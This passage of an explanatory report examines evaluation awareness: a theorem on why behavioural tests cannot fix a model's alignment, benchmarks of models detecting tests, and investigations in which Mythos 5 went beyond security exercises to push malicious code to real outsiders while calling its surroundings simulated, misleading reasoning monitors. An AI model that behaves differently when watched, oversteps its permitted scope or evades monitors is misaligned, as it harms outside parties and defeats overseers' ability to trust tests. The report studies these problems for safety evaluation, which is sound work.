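Dividing the bound of 0.63 per cent by 0.1 gives 6.3 per cent, which is a valid limit on f if the model is no better at recognising the tests it would otherwise fail than other tests. That condition is doubtful, because *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews research showing that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. The correction also requires more tests as the model recognises a larger share of them. Showing a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure if the model recognises none of them, 30,000 if it recognises 90 per cent, and 3 million if it recognises 99.9 per cent. If it recognises every test, no number of tests can establish that limit.

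### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In February 2026 Santos-Grueiro put this problem in general form, using three definitions.

- An evaluation regime is a test procedure. It can produce only a finite set of histories, which are records of what the tester sent and what the model did.
- An alignment hypothesis is a complete account of how a model behaves in every possible history, tested or not.
- A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that is statistically related to the test. The signal need not be conclusive, and the model need not intend to deceive anyone.

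The theorem assumes that the tester observes behaviour only in the finite set of test histories, that the possible models include some whose behaviour depends on the signal, and that at least two of the possible models behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. So no test of this kind can determine which of those models the tester has.

In the proof, the probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of each message from the tester and each reply from the model. Both models have the same reply probabilities throughout the tests, so each possible record has the same probability under both. Repeating the tests therefore produces no evidence that favours one model over the other.

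The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and it could hold for a loan classifier too. But if a tester draws the test cases at random from real use, two classifiers that often differ in use will soon differ in the tests. Evaluation awareness removes that protection, because two models can then differ in most real cases and never in a test.

A simulation shows how much failure rates can differ between testing and use. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. In 100,000 runs of the test, an agent that always avoided lava failed 0.009 per cent of the time, and one that took a risky shortcut whenever guardrails were sparse failed 0.008 per cent of the time. In use, the first agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second failed 48 per cent of the time.

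Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one harmless label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described ordinary use. It chose the right label for every new prompt as long as the instructions kept their original wording. When the instructions were reworded, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The experiment proves that such a model can exist, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one, because this model learned to switch labels from examples written to teach it to do so.

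The theorem rules out identifying a model's alignment from its test behaviour alone, but tests can still bound its behaviour under the tested conditions. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models working as coding assistants would undermine safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is good evidence about how those models behaved in those tests, though they might behave differently elsewhere.

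### How different behaviour can be

A bound on behaviour in tests can also extend to real use if the two are hard enough to tell apart. Imagine the best possible detector, which sees everything the model sees and guesses whether each case is a test. If it is right 55 per cent of the time on an equal mix of tests and real cases, no kind of behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in one than in the other. Otherwise, anyone could beat the detector by watching the model's behaviour. In general,

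difference in failure rates ≤ 2 × (detector's accuracy) − 1

Santos-Grueiro proves a similar limit in terms of how much information the context gives about the test. To keep the difference within 1 percentage point, even the best detector must be right no more than 50.5 per cent of the time. Trying many detectors can't prove that the tests meet this requirement, because a better detector might exist, but finding one that is right more often than that shows that they fail it.

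Language models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were tests. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random test a higher "this is a test" score than a random real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

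An AUROC of 0.89 means that some cutoff on the score is right at least 76 per cent of the time on an equal mix of tests and real use. The limit above would then have to allow for a difference of at least 53 percentage points between the two, which makes it useless as a guarantee. Even with an AUROC of 0.76, the minimum difference is about 31 points.

### What models do when they recognise a test

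A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so researchers also look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning. Companies report such results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Li and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

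The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a 2025 comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how readily they complied with requests in different contexts. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that stated awareness had little effect on what models did. But in the study of war decisions mentioned earlier, one sentence about a test changed models' judgements.

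A small average effect is reassuring if the limit is 5 per cent, but much less so for rare, serious harm, where the limit might be 0.1 per cent and a gap of half a percentage point would be five times that.

### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI found no resulting harm.

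To learn whether this was a one-off, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1 per cent or less.

The newer models showed a large apparent improvement, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test. The rate in use could be much higher than the near-zero rate in these tests.

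Awareness can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted the attack in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful if it thought that real people were involved. So a tester can't assume that the model will fail at least as often in use as in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when it attacked a real person.

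The investigation also found that a model's answers about an action can differ from its behaviour. The researchers replayed the July incident with simulated tools and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, so it would have scored well on a safety test made up of questions. But it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

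### Anthropic's assessment of earlier incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four other cases in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

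During one run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To see whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model clearly drew that conclusion at only 1 per cent of its steps during the run.

Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Only telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated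 way to upload it in 22 per cent of runs.

In these results, the model treated real use as a test, and what it wrote about its situation was a poor guide to what it would do. This complicates the simple idea that a model behaves well in tests and badly in use. Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

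Anthropic also has some evidence that training helps. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. But when Anthropic recreated the type of exercise involved, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. In AISI's simulations, the rate for the same two newer models was 1 per cent or less. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tests and definitions of harm differ, but a developer could choose either test and get a valid bound from it.

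### Measurements inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behavioural evidence, so one reply is to look inside the model. Researchers can often detect a distinction between tests and real use in a model's internal activity, and weakening that activity changes the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users.

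They could confirm that this worked because they had built the difference into the model and knew what to look for. With an ordinary model, a tester would have to show that the adjusted model fails in tests at least as often as the unadjusted one fails in use. If the adjusted model's failure rate could be too low by up to b, the safety test could add b as a margin, as it does for a proxy. But measuring b requires data from real use, and a tester with enough of those data could estimate the failure rate in use directly.

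Anthropic describes its internal evidence about Mythos 5 as weak, and one of the methods it used can produce false explanations. Internal measurements can help testers find problems they would otherwise miss, but they cannot yet restore a statistical guarantee.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also build tests from real use. Li and colleagues describe a method by Williams and colleagues (2025) that removes the last answer from a real conversation and has a new model write a replacement. If the conversations are a random sample of those the new model will face, and the model receives the same instructions and tools as in use, nothing distinguishes the test from real use. The usual bound then applies to the model's rate of harmful answers.

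The match is exact for the first message in a conversation. After that, the context includes answers from an older model, which may read differently from the new model's own. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages, the source of the original conversation still affected how much the rewritten one looked like a test.

Agents are harder to test this way. A tester can take a real record and ask for the next action without carrying it out, but a single action is little evidence of how the agent would behave over a task of 1,000 steps. To test a longer run, the tester has to either let the agent act on real systems or simulate the results of its actions, and the 89 per cent figure for GPT-6 Astra shows how often a model may notice the simulation.

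### Checking a sample of real use

The most direct remedy is to check what the model does after release. If a reviewer picks completed tasks at random, the model can't behave differently on the sampled tasks, because the reviewer chooses them only after the model has finished. These records serve the same purpose as the second source in a fairness audit. The zero-failure rule then gives a valid bound for the period the tasks came from, even if the model can recognise tests.

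The reviewer still has to notice the failures. Developers often use another model for this, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 upload, because the reasoning led them to believe that the environment was simulated. Human checks on a random sample can correct for a lenient monitor if people look at the actions and their effects as well as the model's explanation.

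Monitors that block actions as they happen could prevent some harm. The filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents that the company studied in depth. But even if those incidents were a random sample, this result would show only that the filters miss fewer than 63 per cent of such incidents.

A random sample of real use also provides evidence only after people have relied on the model. A developer can limit the damage by releasing the model for low-risk tasks first, but the bound then covers only those tasks. The model may act differently when it gets access to a bank account or a power station, and a random sample of that work could reveal harm only after it had happened.
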